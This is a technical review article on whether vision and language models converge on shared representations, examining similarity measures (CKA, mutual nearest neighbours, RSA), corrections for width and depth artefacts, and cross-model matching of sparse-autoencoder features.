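f_img(x_a) · f_img(x_b) − c_img = PMI(z_a, z_b) = f_text(y_a) · f_text(y_b) − c_text

where z_a and z_b are the underlying events and the c's are constants. The two models now have the same kernel up to a constant, though neither has received the other's kind of data.

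The result depends on these assumptions:

- The world consists of a finite number of discrete events.
- Each kind of observation preserves all the information about an event and adds none of its own.
- "Close together" means the same for pictures and text.
- Both learners are contrastive and have enough data, and training finds the optimum.
- Some set of vectors has inner products equal to the PMI values plus a constant.

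The last assumption is needed because not every table of numbers is a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is smooth enough, meaning that different events all occur together at similar rates, and never more often than chance. They call this condition "somewhat strict". Rain and umbrellas would break it, because they occur together more often than chance. The condition isn't necessary, so suitable vectors may exist in many worlds that don't meet it, and the researchers think an approximate fit would be enough for convergence.

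The predicted match between vision and language models follows mainly from the assumption that pictures and text carry identical information. Under that assumption, any learner whose kernel depends only on how often observations occur together would reach the same kernel from either source. The derivation adds an account of what that kernel contains, but it fits the experiment loosely. The language models in the experiment learned by predicting the next token, not by contrasting pairs. And because centring removes the constants, the derivation implies a CKA of exactly 1 between a perfect vision model and a perfect language model, whereas the researchers saw hardly any trend in CKA.

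"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests the idea on colours. It computes pointwise mutual information from how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately takes the representations of 20 colour words from two language models. Plotted in three dimensions, both give roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. The plots are suggestive, but colour is an easy case because it has few dimensions and people name colours by how they look.

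*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) has since proved a similar result for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to give similar representations to two "views" of the same thing, under a constraint that prevents them from representing everything identically. If an image network and a text network train on pairs of views that link the same states of the world, and the best solution is unique apart from rotation, their learned representations differ at most by a rotation. The theorem still assumes a finite world and perfect training.

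Their work also suggests why ordinary language models match vision models only partly. Two captions of one scene share little except the scene, whereas two pieces of one caption also share its wording. Next-token prediction resembles the second case because a passage and its continuation come from the same document. A text network trained on pairs of captions scored 0.109 against DINOv2 on the Wikipedia set after 21.6 million training samples, while next-token prediction on the same texts needed 900 million to reach 0.111. However, pairing captions by scene gives the text network information about which descriptions belong together, so its agreement with a vision model is less independent than an ordinary language model's.

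### Information that pictures and words do not share

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and texts don't carry identical information. A description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one, and no picture clearly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". The researchers therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models align only as far as their inputs share information and their capacity allows.

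They tested this by having a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. The more detail a caption kept, the better its representation matched that of the picture. This fits the weaker version, but it also means a score depends heavily on the test captions. Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four researchers and disagrees with them, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and texts contain very similar information by design, while most of what people encounter is hard to translate in this way. The pairs may also favour human concepts, since people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the caption.

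The hypothesis also applies only to systems that must do many things well. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and either might work best with shortcuts that don't reflect the world accurately. Huh and colleagues had not seen the same convergence in robotics, where data is expensive to collect and there is no standard way to represent the state of the world.

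"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also suggests that models could grow more alike because the people who build them make similar choices, and not because of the structure of the world. AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on existing chips. Comparing vision models with language models doesn't rule this out, since all the models in the main experiment were transformers.

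## The vision and language comparison repeated with corrections

Gröger and colleagues showed that a model's width and depth can each raise similarity scores even if two representations have nothing in common. The stronger models in the experiment by Huh and colleagues were mostly larger, with wider layers and more of them, so a trend towards higher scores in these models could be partly or entirely an artefact of their size.

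### Width raises CKA

Take two unrelated representations X and Y, each with n rows (one per input) and d columns. Every entry is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Ideally the pair would score 0. Linear CKA divides ‖XᵀY‖² by ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖, and one can estimate each part by counting entries:

- XᵀY has d² entries, each a sum of n random products with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected square of such a sum is n, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about d²n.
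- XᵀX has d diagonal entries, which are sums of n squares and come to about n each, so their squares add up to dn². The other entries, roughly d² of them, behave like those of XᵀY and add d²n. The total is dn(n + d), and ‖YᵀY‖² is about the same.

This gives

CKA ≈ d²n / [dn(n + d)] = d / (n + d)

With the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, two unrelated representations would score about 0.33 at a width of 512 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. The score rises with width because a wide space has room for all the inputs to be nearly at right angles to one another. Each model's table of similarities then has large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones everywhere else, so any two such tables look alike.

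Width also inflates the score when the models do agree. If the CKA of two representations would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, the same calculation gives (0.25n + d)/(n + d), which is 0.50 at width 512 and 0.85 at width 4,096. The chance level of mKNN, k/(n − 1), is about 0.01 at any width.

Trained models don't spread their variance evenly over all dimensions, so their chance levels are lower than this formula implies. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact version. If one pairs the inputs of models A and B at random, the expected CKA is

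√(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ's are the variances along a representation's main directions. It measures the effective number of dimensions. If two layers each have 4,096 entries but spread nearly all their variance evenly over 20 directions, their chance level is only about 0.02. PR can differ greatly between layers of the same model.

### Depth raises the best score

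Huh and colleagues reported the best score from all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average with 100 pairs and 3.2 with 1,024. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

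The two artefacts also add to each other, because deeper models tend to be wider. The search then selects from more pairs of layers, and width has already inflated their scores.

### Correcting the scores by shuffling captions

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly:

1. Score every pair of layers on the real pictures and captions, and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, using the same shuffle at every layer.
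3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat the last two steps several hundred times.
5. Pool these scores with s and find the threshold τ that about 95% of them do not exceed.
6. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if this is negative.

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1. Shuffling breaks the link between the two models but preserves each model's own geometry, so the method doesn't depend on the bell-curve assumption above. If the inputs are interchangeable, the method guarantees that two unrelated models have at most a 5% chance of scoring above zero. If the set contained ten photographs of one church, for example, the shuffle would have to account for that grouping.

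The order of the steps matters. In simulations with unrelated data, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still produced scores that rose with depth.

### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original Wikipedia set. For each measure, they computed the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

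| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All inner products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | Inner products, without each input's match to itself | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | Which inputs are the 10 nearest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | Which inputs are the 100 nearest | 0.79 | 0.79 |

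The trend in shared neighbours is almost unchanged. The trend in global similarity is much weaker but still present, with a correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs remained significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so pictures and captions do share some global structure, but it is less certain that they share more of it as models improve. Huh and colleagues had seen only a weak trend in CKA and didn't rely on it, so the correction takes away little of their evidence.

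The researchers also compared local distances with a version of CKA that first turns each distance r into exp(−r²/2σ²), which is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for everything else. With σ = 0.1, the corrected scores were about zero. The researchers concluded that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are.

This test is weaker than it looks. Koepke and colleagues report that a picture in this set has an average cosine of 0.80 with its nearest neighbour. If the vectors have length 1, as in the original procedure, the squared distance r² is 0.4 and the transformed value is about two billionths, so nearly all the entries the test compares are effectively zero. With σ = 0.5, significant agreement reappeared.

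Gröger and colleagues use these results to propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They named it after Aristotle, Plato's student, because his *Categories* discusses things defined by their relation to other things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with identical geometry must also have identical neighbours, but not the other way round.

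Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a reason why models might share neighbours but not distances. In their model, each object has a small set of attributes that is the same for every network, but each network gives those attributes its own directions and weights. A bus and a fire engine share the attributes "vehicle" and "on a road", so every good network places them close together. The exact distance depends on how heavily each network weights each attribute, and on noise.

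They also suggest that part of the width effect is real, because attribute directions interfere less in a wider space. Across 30 models, they found that the directions extracted by sparse autoencoders overlapped less in wider models. But this kind of gain depends on the correct pairing of pictures and captions, so the correction based on shuffling should not remove it.

### The score falls on larger sets

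In a set of 1,024 pictures, the 10 nearest neighbours are the closest 1%. Koepke and colleagues argue that comparing neighbours in such a small set tests only coarse agreement. The set may contain just one other car, so both models choose it for lack of anything closer. In a large collection, the models may make different but reasonable choices, with the vision model finding a car in the same pose and the language model finding a caption about the same make of car.

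To test this, they kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for each model's neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, the score between DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when k was always 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable.

The chance level falls too, to less than one in a million with k = 10 and 15 million items, so a score of 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times chance. The researchers reply that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, however unlikely such agreement is by chance. They also found that most of the remaining matches in the largest collections were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently.

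Several checks make it unlikely that the fall is just a by-product of searching more items. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes kept a k = 1 score of about 0.6 as the collection grew to a million, and two DINOv2 models stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. These are easy comparisons because the models in each pair have so much in common, but DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which come from different developers and learned in different ways, also held up far better than pictures and captions did. Choosing the best layers afresh for each collection size didn't prevent the fall. Replacing the captions with descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores overall but didn't prevent it either.

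When Koepke and colleagues gave each caption 12 generated pictures instead of one, mKNN fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA hardly changed. They treat this as a flaw in mKNN, because a picture's nearest neighbours are then other pictures of the same caption. This means that a fall in mKNN alone does not show that two models organise their inputs differently, and that much of the argument depends on comparisons within one kind of data.

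### Newer language models stop following the trend

Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. They fitted a line relating benchmark performance to similarity with DINOv2 in the 19 older models, then checked whether it predicted the 36 newer ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average for each of them. The newer models were more capable but no more similar to DINOv2. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the line still explained 30% and 49% of the variation.

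Instruction tuning can't explain the result on the reasoning tests, because recent models without it also failed to follow the trend. The vision models stayed the same throughout, so better language models might still become more similar to better vision models. Nobody has yet tested the two improving together at this scale.

The trend also depends on how many neighbours are compared. Among a million items, stronger language models shared no more of their 10 nearest neighbours with DINOv2 than weaker ones did. The trend returned when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection.

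### Are only coarse categories shared?

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. On this reading, the "local" agreement that survives in Gröger's analysis is coarse, because 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the set. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as one kind of animal perceives it, and suggest that the two kinds of model have overlapping Umwelten rather than one shared picture of reality.

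For a closer look, they paired ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with long generated captions. They compared CKA with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which inputs vary most, while RSA counts every pair equally. Agreement between pictures and captions was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA.

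Reducing each representation to its three strongest directions raised the RSA between pictures and captions from 0.55 to 0.75. Two vision models, or two language models, agree closely on the full ranking, so the weaker directions contain structure that is consistent within one kind of data but differs between pictures and text.

One of their results fits poorly with this conclusion. When they computed RSA separately within each category, agreement between pictures and captions was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. When they compared only the category averages, RSA between pictures and captions was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the agreement between vision models, pictures and captions seem to agree about as well within categories as between them. The experiment supports a large gap in the overall ranking more clearly than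 a simple split between shared categories and unshared detail.

### Shared links without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison behind the Aristotelian hypothesis changed two things at once. mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain the loss of the CKA trend.

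They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they build a minimum spanning tree by adding the shortest links first and skipping any link between inputs already connected. The tree joins all n inputs with n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After the shuffling correction, all 204 model pairs scored above chance, and the score generally rose with model size, much as mKNN does.

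To make the scores depend on distance again, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of exp(−|log(a/b)|/t), where a and b are its rescaled lengths in the two models and t sets the tolerance. If the lengths are 1.0 and 1.1, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. At these three settings, mKNN fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score fell at nearly the same rate.

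Any imperfect match would lose most of its score under a strict enough tolerance, as You and colleagues acknowledge. They put more weight on the trend with model size, which flattened as the tolerance tightened. The figures at the looser settings suggest that the two lengths of a typical shared link differ by roughly 10–20%. That is a fairly close match, though distances in high-dimensional spaces often vary little anyway.

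The tree is also less global than it appears. Shi and colleagues point out that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the model pairs they examined, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1. Models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but it is unclear whether that share grows with model size. The evidence for global agreement that ignores distances therefore comes from a small part of the tree.

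### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies seem to conflict largely because they test different things. They call a test an alignment criterion. It specifies which relation among the inputs two models must agree on, how closely, at what scale and under what procedure. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Ordered in this way, the criteria form a lattice, a structure in which some are stronger than others and some are not comparable. The main ones, from strongest to weakest, are:

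| What the models must agree on | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | The idealised derivation by Huh and colleagues |
| All distances up to a common scale factor | CKA, in Gröger and colleagues |
| The order of all distances | RSA, in Koepke and colleagues |
| Which k inputs are nearest to each input | mKNN, in all of these studies |

The spanning tree is also weaker than the order of all distances, but for a given k, neither the spanning tree nor the nearest-neighbour criterion determines the other.

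The claim that models are converging on one representation therefore belongs at the top of this ordering, but its main evidence comes from the bottom. Squaring every distance in a model, for example, would leave all its neighbours the same but lower its CKA with the original. The ordering strictly holds only for perfect agreement. Two models can have a fairly high CKA and still share few of their 10 nearest neighbours, as in the experiment with 12 pictures per caption.

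If vision and language models differed only by such a stretching of distances, they would still rank all distances in the same order, so each input would have the same neighbours in both. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting curves that convert one model's distances into the other's. Allowing any rising curve instead of a straight line explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch, so the models do differ in which inputs they place closer together.

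### Whether the correction removed a real trend

The shuffling correction may also have removed some real similarity along with the chance similarity. Chance levels for CKA vary between layers. Shi and colleagues show that the threshold for the best pair of layers follows the highest chance level in the whole search, even if the best real score came from other layers.

Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.50 and none of its layers has a chance level above 0.10. With a threshold of 0.10, its corrected score is 0.44. A larger model reaches 0.60 at a layer that also has a chance level of 0.10, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.35. The shuffled maximum comes from that layer, so the threshold is 0.35 and the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.35)/0.65, or 0.38. The larger model now appears less similar, although it scored higher at a layer with the same chance level. The correction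 is still a valid test of whether two models share anything, but the corrected scores can mislead when used to compare models of different sizes.

Shi and colleagues measured how consistently CKA rises with size within four families of language models, where 1 means that it always rises and −1 that it always falls:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
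| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the highest chance level. When the researchers instead corrected CKA at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

That conclusion seems right, but their explanation is incomplete. On LLaMA-1, correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which they had not predicted. The comparison includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. The two groups' results for unbiased CKA are also hard to reconcile. Unbiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, so the correction should hardly matter, and Shi and colleagues found that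 it changed the trend within families by at most 0.06. Yet across all pairs, Gröger and colleagues saw the correlation drop from 0.65 to −0.01.

The original clipping of extreme entries, an apparently minor step, may matter more than any of this. When Shi and colleagues compared middle layers without it, the BLOOMZ trend in CKA changed from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in mKNN from 0.84 to −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it shows that even the trend in shared neighbours, which had persisted in every shuffle test, can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors.

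### Set size as a change of scale

Shi and colleagues also reinterpret the fall in scores on larger sets. With k fixed, each input's k nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, so the score compares the models over shorter distances. On sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, the median k = 10 score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other whenever k was the same fraction of the set. The fall is therefore at least partly due to a change in what the score measures.

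Koepke and colleagues would accept most of this, since they too describe a larger set as a finer test. The new measurements support their main comparison, that agreement between vision and language models falls faster than agreement between models of the same kind as the test becomes finer. Each doubling of the set cut the score by about a third for vision and language models, by about 14% for pairs of vision models, and by almost nothing for copies of one language model trained from different random seeds.

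### Where the studies agree

None of these studies contradicts the finding that vision and language models share far more neighbours than chance when a neighbourhood is about 1% of a small set. None finds that the models have the same distances between items, or that a vision model and a language model agree on fine detail as well as two vision models do. Their results differ on whether global similarity increases with model size, and the latest results make it less certain that the number of shared neighbours will keep increasing.

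The lack of agreement on distances may not matter much for the question of natural concepts. Two models can both separate birds from churches without agreeing on how far apart the two groups are, or on which sparrow most resembles which finch. But sharing 1 or 2 of 10 neighbours in a set of 1,024 is a lenient test. Many different ways of dividing up the pictures would pass it, including some that draw the boundary of "bird" in slightly different places. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that models won't differ in this way.

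## Sparse-autoencoder features matched between models

Matching individual features tests more directly than nearest-neighbour scores whether a concept such as "bird" has the same boundary in two models. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons, but their method misses any feature spread over several neurons. Other researchers have since matched the latents of sparse autoencoders, using a separate dictionary for each model. However, a dictionary depends on its own training run as well as on the model, so two dictionaries can differ even when the models are the same.

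### Pairing latents and comparing their directions

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the hypothesis that corresponding latents have similar arrangements in different models, even if the dictionaries as a whole differ. If the latents for "king" and "queen" point in similar directions in one model, for example, their counterparts in another model should too. The test has six steps:

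1. Run the same text through both models and record how strongly each latent fires on each token.
2. Pair every latent of model A with the latent of model B whose activations correlate with it most.
3. Discard the pairs that fail a series of filters.
4. Write the decoder vectors of the remaining latents (the directions that the SAE adds up to rebuild a representation) into two tables, with partners on the same row.
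5. Compare the tables using two scores that ignore rotation.
6. Shuffle the pairs, score them again and use the average as a baseline.

One of the scores is RSA, applied here to the distances between latents instead of inputs. The other is singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which first reduces each table to its main directions of variation. It then finds a weighted sum of columns in each table so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. It repeats this for further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones and averages the correlations. SVCCA is more lenient because it can reweight directions to find a fit, while RSA compares the distances as they are.

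The pairing uses activations, but the scoring uses weights, so latents that match well can still score low. In some cases, paired latents had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03.

Features were most similar in the middle layers. Those from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google, had an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B reached an SVCCA score of 0.30 at a late layer. The first layer of a model never scored significantly above shuffled pairs.

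Lan and colleagues also scored groups of latents on a common theme. GPT-4 supplied lists of words for each theme, the researchers pruned them, and a latent joined a group if one of the listed words was among the five tokens that excited it most. For these groups, the baseline shuffles partners within the group. The table gives results for layer 3 of Pythia-70M against layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B against layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B:

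| Group | Pythia latents | Pythia SVCCA (shuffled) | Pythia RSA | Gemma SVCCA (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 0.60 (0.12) |

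All of these except countries in Gemma beat the baseline at the 5% level. The Pythia RSA for the names of months, which are a human convention, was 0.76, higher than for any group in the table. The nature group, with words like "tree" and "rain", scored only 0.22. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is natural.

### What the filters leave out

Several choices in this procedure favour agreement. Correlating latents token by token requires models that share a tokenizer, so Lan and colleagues compared models from the same family. The two Pythia models were also trained on the same text. Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version had an SVCCA score of 0.84, but the second model is a modified copy of the first, so their agreement is not evidence that separate training leads to the same concepts.

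The filters had a larger effect, removing about 80% of the pairs in a typical comparison and 93% in the Llama one. The first filter drops latents that fire most on punctuation, spaces or line breaks. The researchers sensibly want to avoid false matches. One latent may fire on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" because it tracks names, and another on the mark in "that cat ate!" because it tracks food. With little text, the procedure might pair them because both fire on exclamation marks. But the researchers also justify the filter on the grounds that it raises the scores. In a test with two SAEs on one tiny model, filtering out full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while filtering out seven random tokens changed nothing.

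Another filter requires the two latents to share at least one of their top five tokens. This guarantees some agreement in meaning before the geometric comparison, and it favours latents tied to particular words.

Removing many-to-one matches matters most for the question of natural concepts. Suppose model A has separate latents for "dog" and "puppy", while model B has one latent for both. Both of A's latents match the same latent in B, so the filter deletes them. The remaining pairs mostly represent concepts that the two models divide in the same way. In one comparison of Pythia layers, this filter cut the number of pairs from 7,788 to 3,152, out of 32,768 latents, and raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. One would look among the deleted pairs for exceptions to Wentworth's prediction that natural concepts are spaced apart.

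The Pythia comparison used only 30,000 tokens for dictionaries of 32,768 latents, which adds some noise. A latent that fires only once in those tokens correlates perfectly with any other latent that fires only on the same token, even if the two would behave differently on other text. Results with 90,000 tokens were similar, but that is still far fewer than the 100 million tokens Gurnee and colleagues used to match neurons.

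### Is random pairing a strong enough baseline?

Shuffling all the pairs destroys every kind of correspondence, so scoring above that baseline shows only that the pairs carry some information. For example, two models might each have 12 latents for days and 12 for emotions, with each group forming a tight cluster but the arrangements within the clusters unrelated between models. The RSA would still be about 0.75, because in both models every distance within a cluster is smaller than every distance between clusters. Shuffling all the pairs would lower the score to about zero, but shuffling only within the clusters would leave it at 0.75, showing that the models agree on the topic and nothing finer.

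The group scores come closer to this stricter test because partners are shuffled within a theme, but a theme can also contain clusters. The 24 emotion latents in Pythia-70M cover only 13 words, including four latents for "free", four for "pain" and three for "smile". If both models only placed latents for the same word close together, RSA would be about 0.19. The actual score is 0.46, so the models probably also agree on something about how these words relate. The larger groups have an RSA of about 0.10, which leaves much less agreement to explain.

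Lan and colleagues suggest, but did not run, another baseline that replaces the themed sets of latent pairs with random sets of well-correlated pairs. This would show whether latents on one theme agree more than other well-matched latents do. They did compare a trained Pythia-70M with a randomly weighted version and found very little similarity. This control is limited because they trained their own SAEs on much less text than the public ones, and kept only 2–4% of pairs even between ordinary trained models. It also pairs a trained network with a random one, so it doesn't test whether the shared text and tokenizer could produce agreement between two random networks.

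### Transformers and Mamba

All the language models so far are transformers, so what they share could come from their architecture. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a model of similar size that has no attention heads. Mamba instead carries a running summary of the text, called its state, which it updates at every token. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile.

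The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They ran a million tokens through both models and gave each Pythia latent a score equal to its highest correlation with any Mamba latent at any layer. They applied no filters, so the average covers the whole dictionary. They then repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia:

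| What differs from the original Pythia dictionaries | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE seed only | 0.81 |
| Model seed, with new SAEs | 0.76 |
| Architecture (Mamba), with new SAEs | 0.74 |

More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95. For over 60%, the score was almost the same whether Pythia was compared with Mamba or with the second Pythia model. Partners also appeared at similar relative depths. For example, a latent in layer 4 of 12 usually had its match near layer 8 of 24. A comparison with RWKV, another design without standard attention, gave slightly lower scores. Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba hardly matched.

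The search slightly favours Mamba, because it has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidates. More importantly, the best matches tend to be the least interesting. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly fire on a single token, such as a prefix, digit or punctuation mark. Most latents for broader themes scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below 0.2 usually had no discernible meaning. Wang and colleagues argue that two latents with a middling score may still track the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. That is possible, but two latents with slightly different boundaries would produce the same score.

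They also compared how the two models continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Harry Potter ran" and later "Harry", a good model predicts "Potter". In a transformer, one attention head marks the position of "Potter" as coming after "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a second head, called an induction head, finds the position with that mark and copies the token there.

To find Mamba's version, the researchers replaced parts of its internal state with values from a run on altered text. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the correct token's score by 8 to 10 points, while doing so in most other layers had little effect. Just before that state, a short convolution (a weighted mix of the last few tokens) combines information about "Harry" and "Potter", and the later "Harry" retrieves it. Both models therefore store the pair and look it up by its first word.

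The timing differs, because Mamba writes the pair into its state at "ran", one token after "Potter". Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. They also saw it in a second task, in which the model must work out who received an object, and could not explain why it forms. Their comparison of the two circuits is qualitative, with no similarity score, but it is good evidence that architecture alone doesn't determine how a model handles repetition. The shared text and tokenizer remain possible causes of the matches.

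### Two dictionaries for the same model

In the table above, the average correlation is 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba, and 0.81 between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. The SAEs could therefore account for 0.19 of the 0.26 shortfall from a perfect correlation, or nearly three quarters of the apparent difference between the two architectures.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on one model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Both SAEs describe the same space, so they could compare directions without learning a map or correlating activations. They matched latents one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same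 partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds shared only some of their latents. The share was 30% for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, and 42% for Pythia-160M, with 32,768. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia dictionary appeared in no other. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's representations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

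The 30% figure depends on how the SAEs were built and trained. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with the sparsity penalty used by Bricken and colleagues than for TopK SAEs, a newer type that keeps only the k most active latents for each token.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The overlap is higher than in the previous study partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule didn't use encoder vectors. SAEs trained with the older penalty had almost no unstable latents but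 reconstructed the model's representations less accurately.

Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Among latents with good automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of the unstable ones and 11% of the stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% and 32%, respectively. This qualifies the pattern in Wang's data. Latents for common single tokens match well, but latents for rare word fragments may not reappear even in the same model.

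As a group, the unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and it was nearly the same part in every run, so they were not simply noise. Li and colleagues had similarly suggested that the neurons of two networks may cover one region using different axes. To test whether this could happen in SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did find the plane.

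This plausibly explains some of the missing overlap, though the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable latent. The shared region is also large, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, so recovering it is much easier than recovering individual latents. The result means that a concept absent from one dictionary may still be present in the model. But if many sets of axes describe a region equally well, there is no particular reason to treat the latents an SAE learns there as the model's concepts, and even less reason to treat them as natural concepts.

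A shared seed can instead create agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, which Lan and colleagues used for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. The shared seed is unlikely to affect matches between models of different widths, but it could inflate the match between Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues observed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that decoder vectors often stay close to their random starting values during training, which would make any such inflation larger.

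### Latents from untrained networks

Researchers often identify a latent by a label, a short description that a language model writes after seeing the texts on which the latent fires. One could then match two models by looking for latents with the same label in their dictionaries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a serious problem with relying on labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

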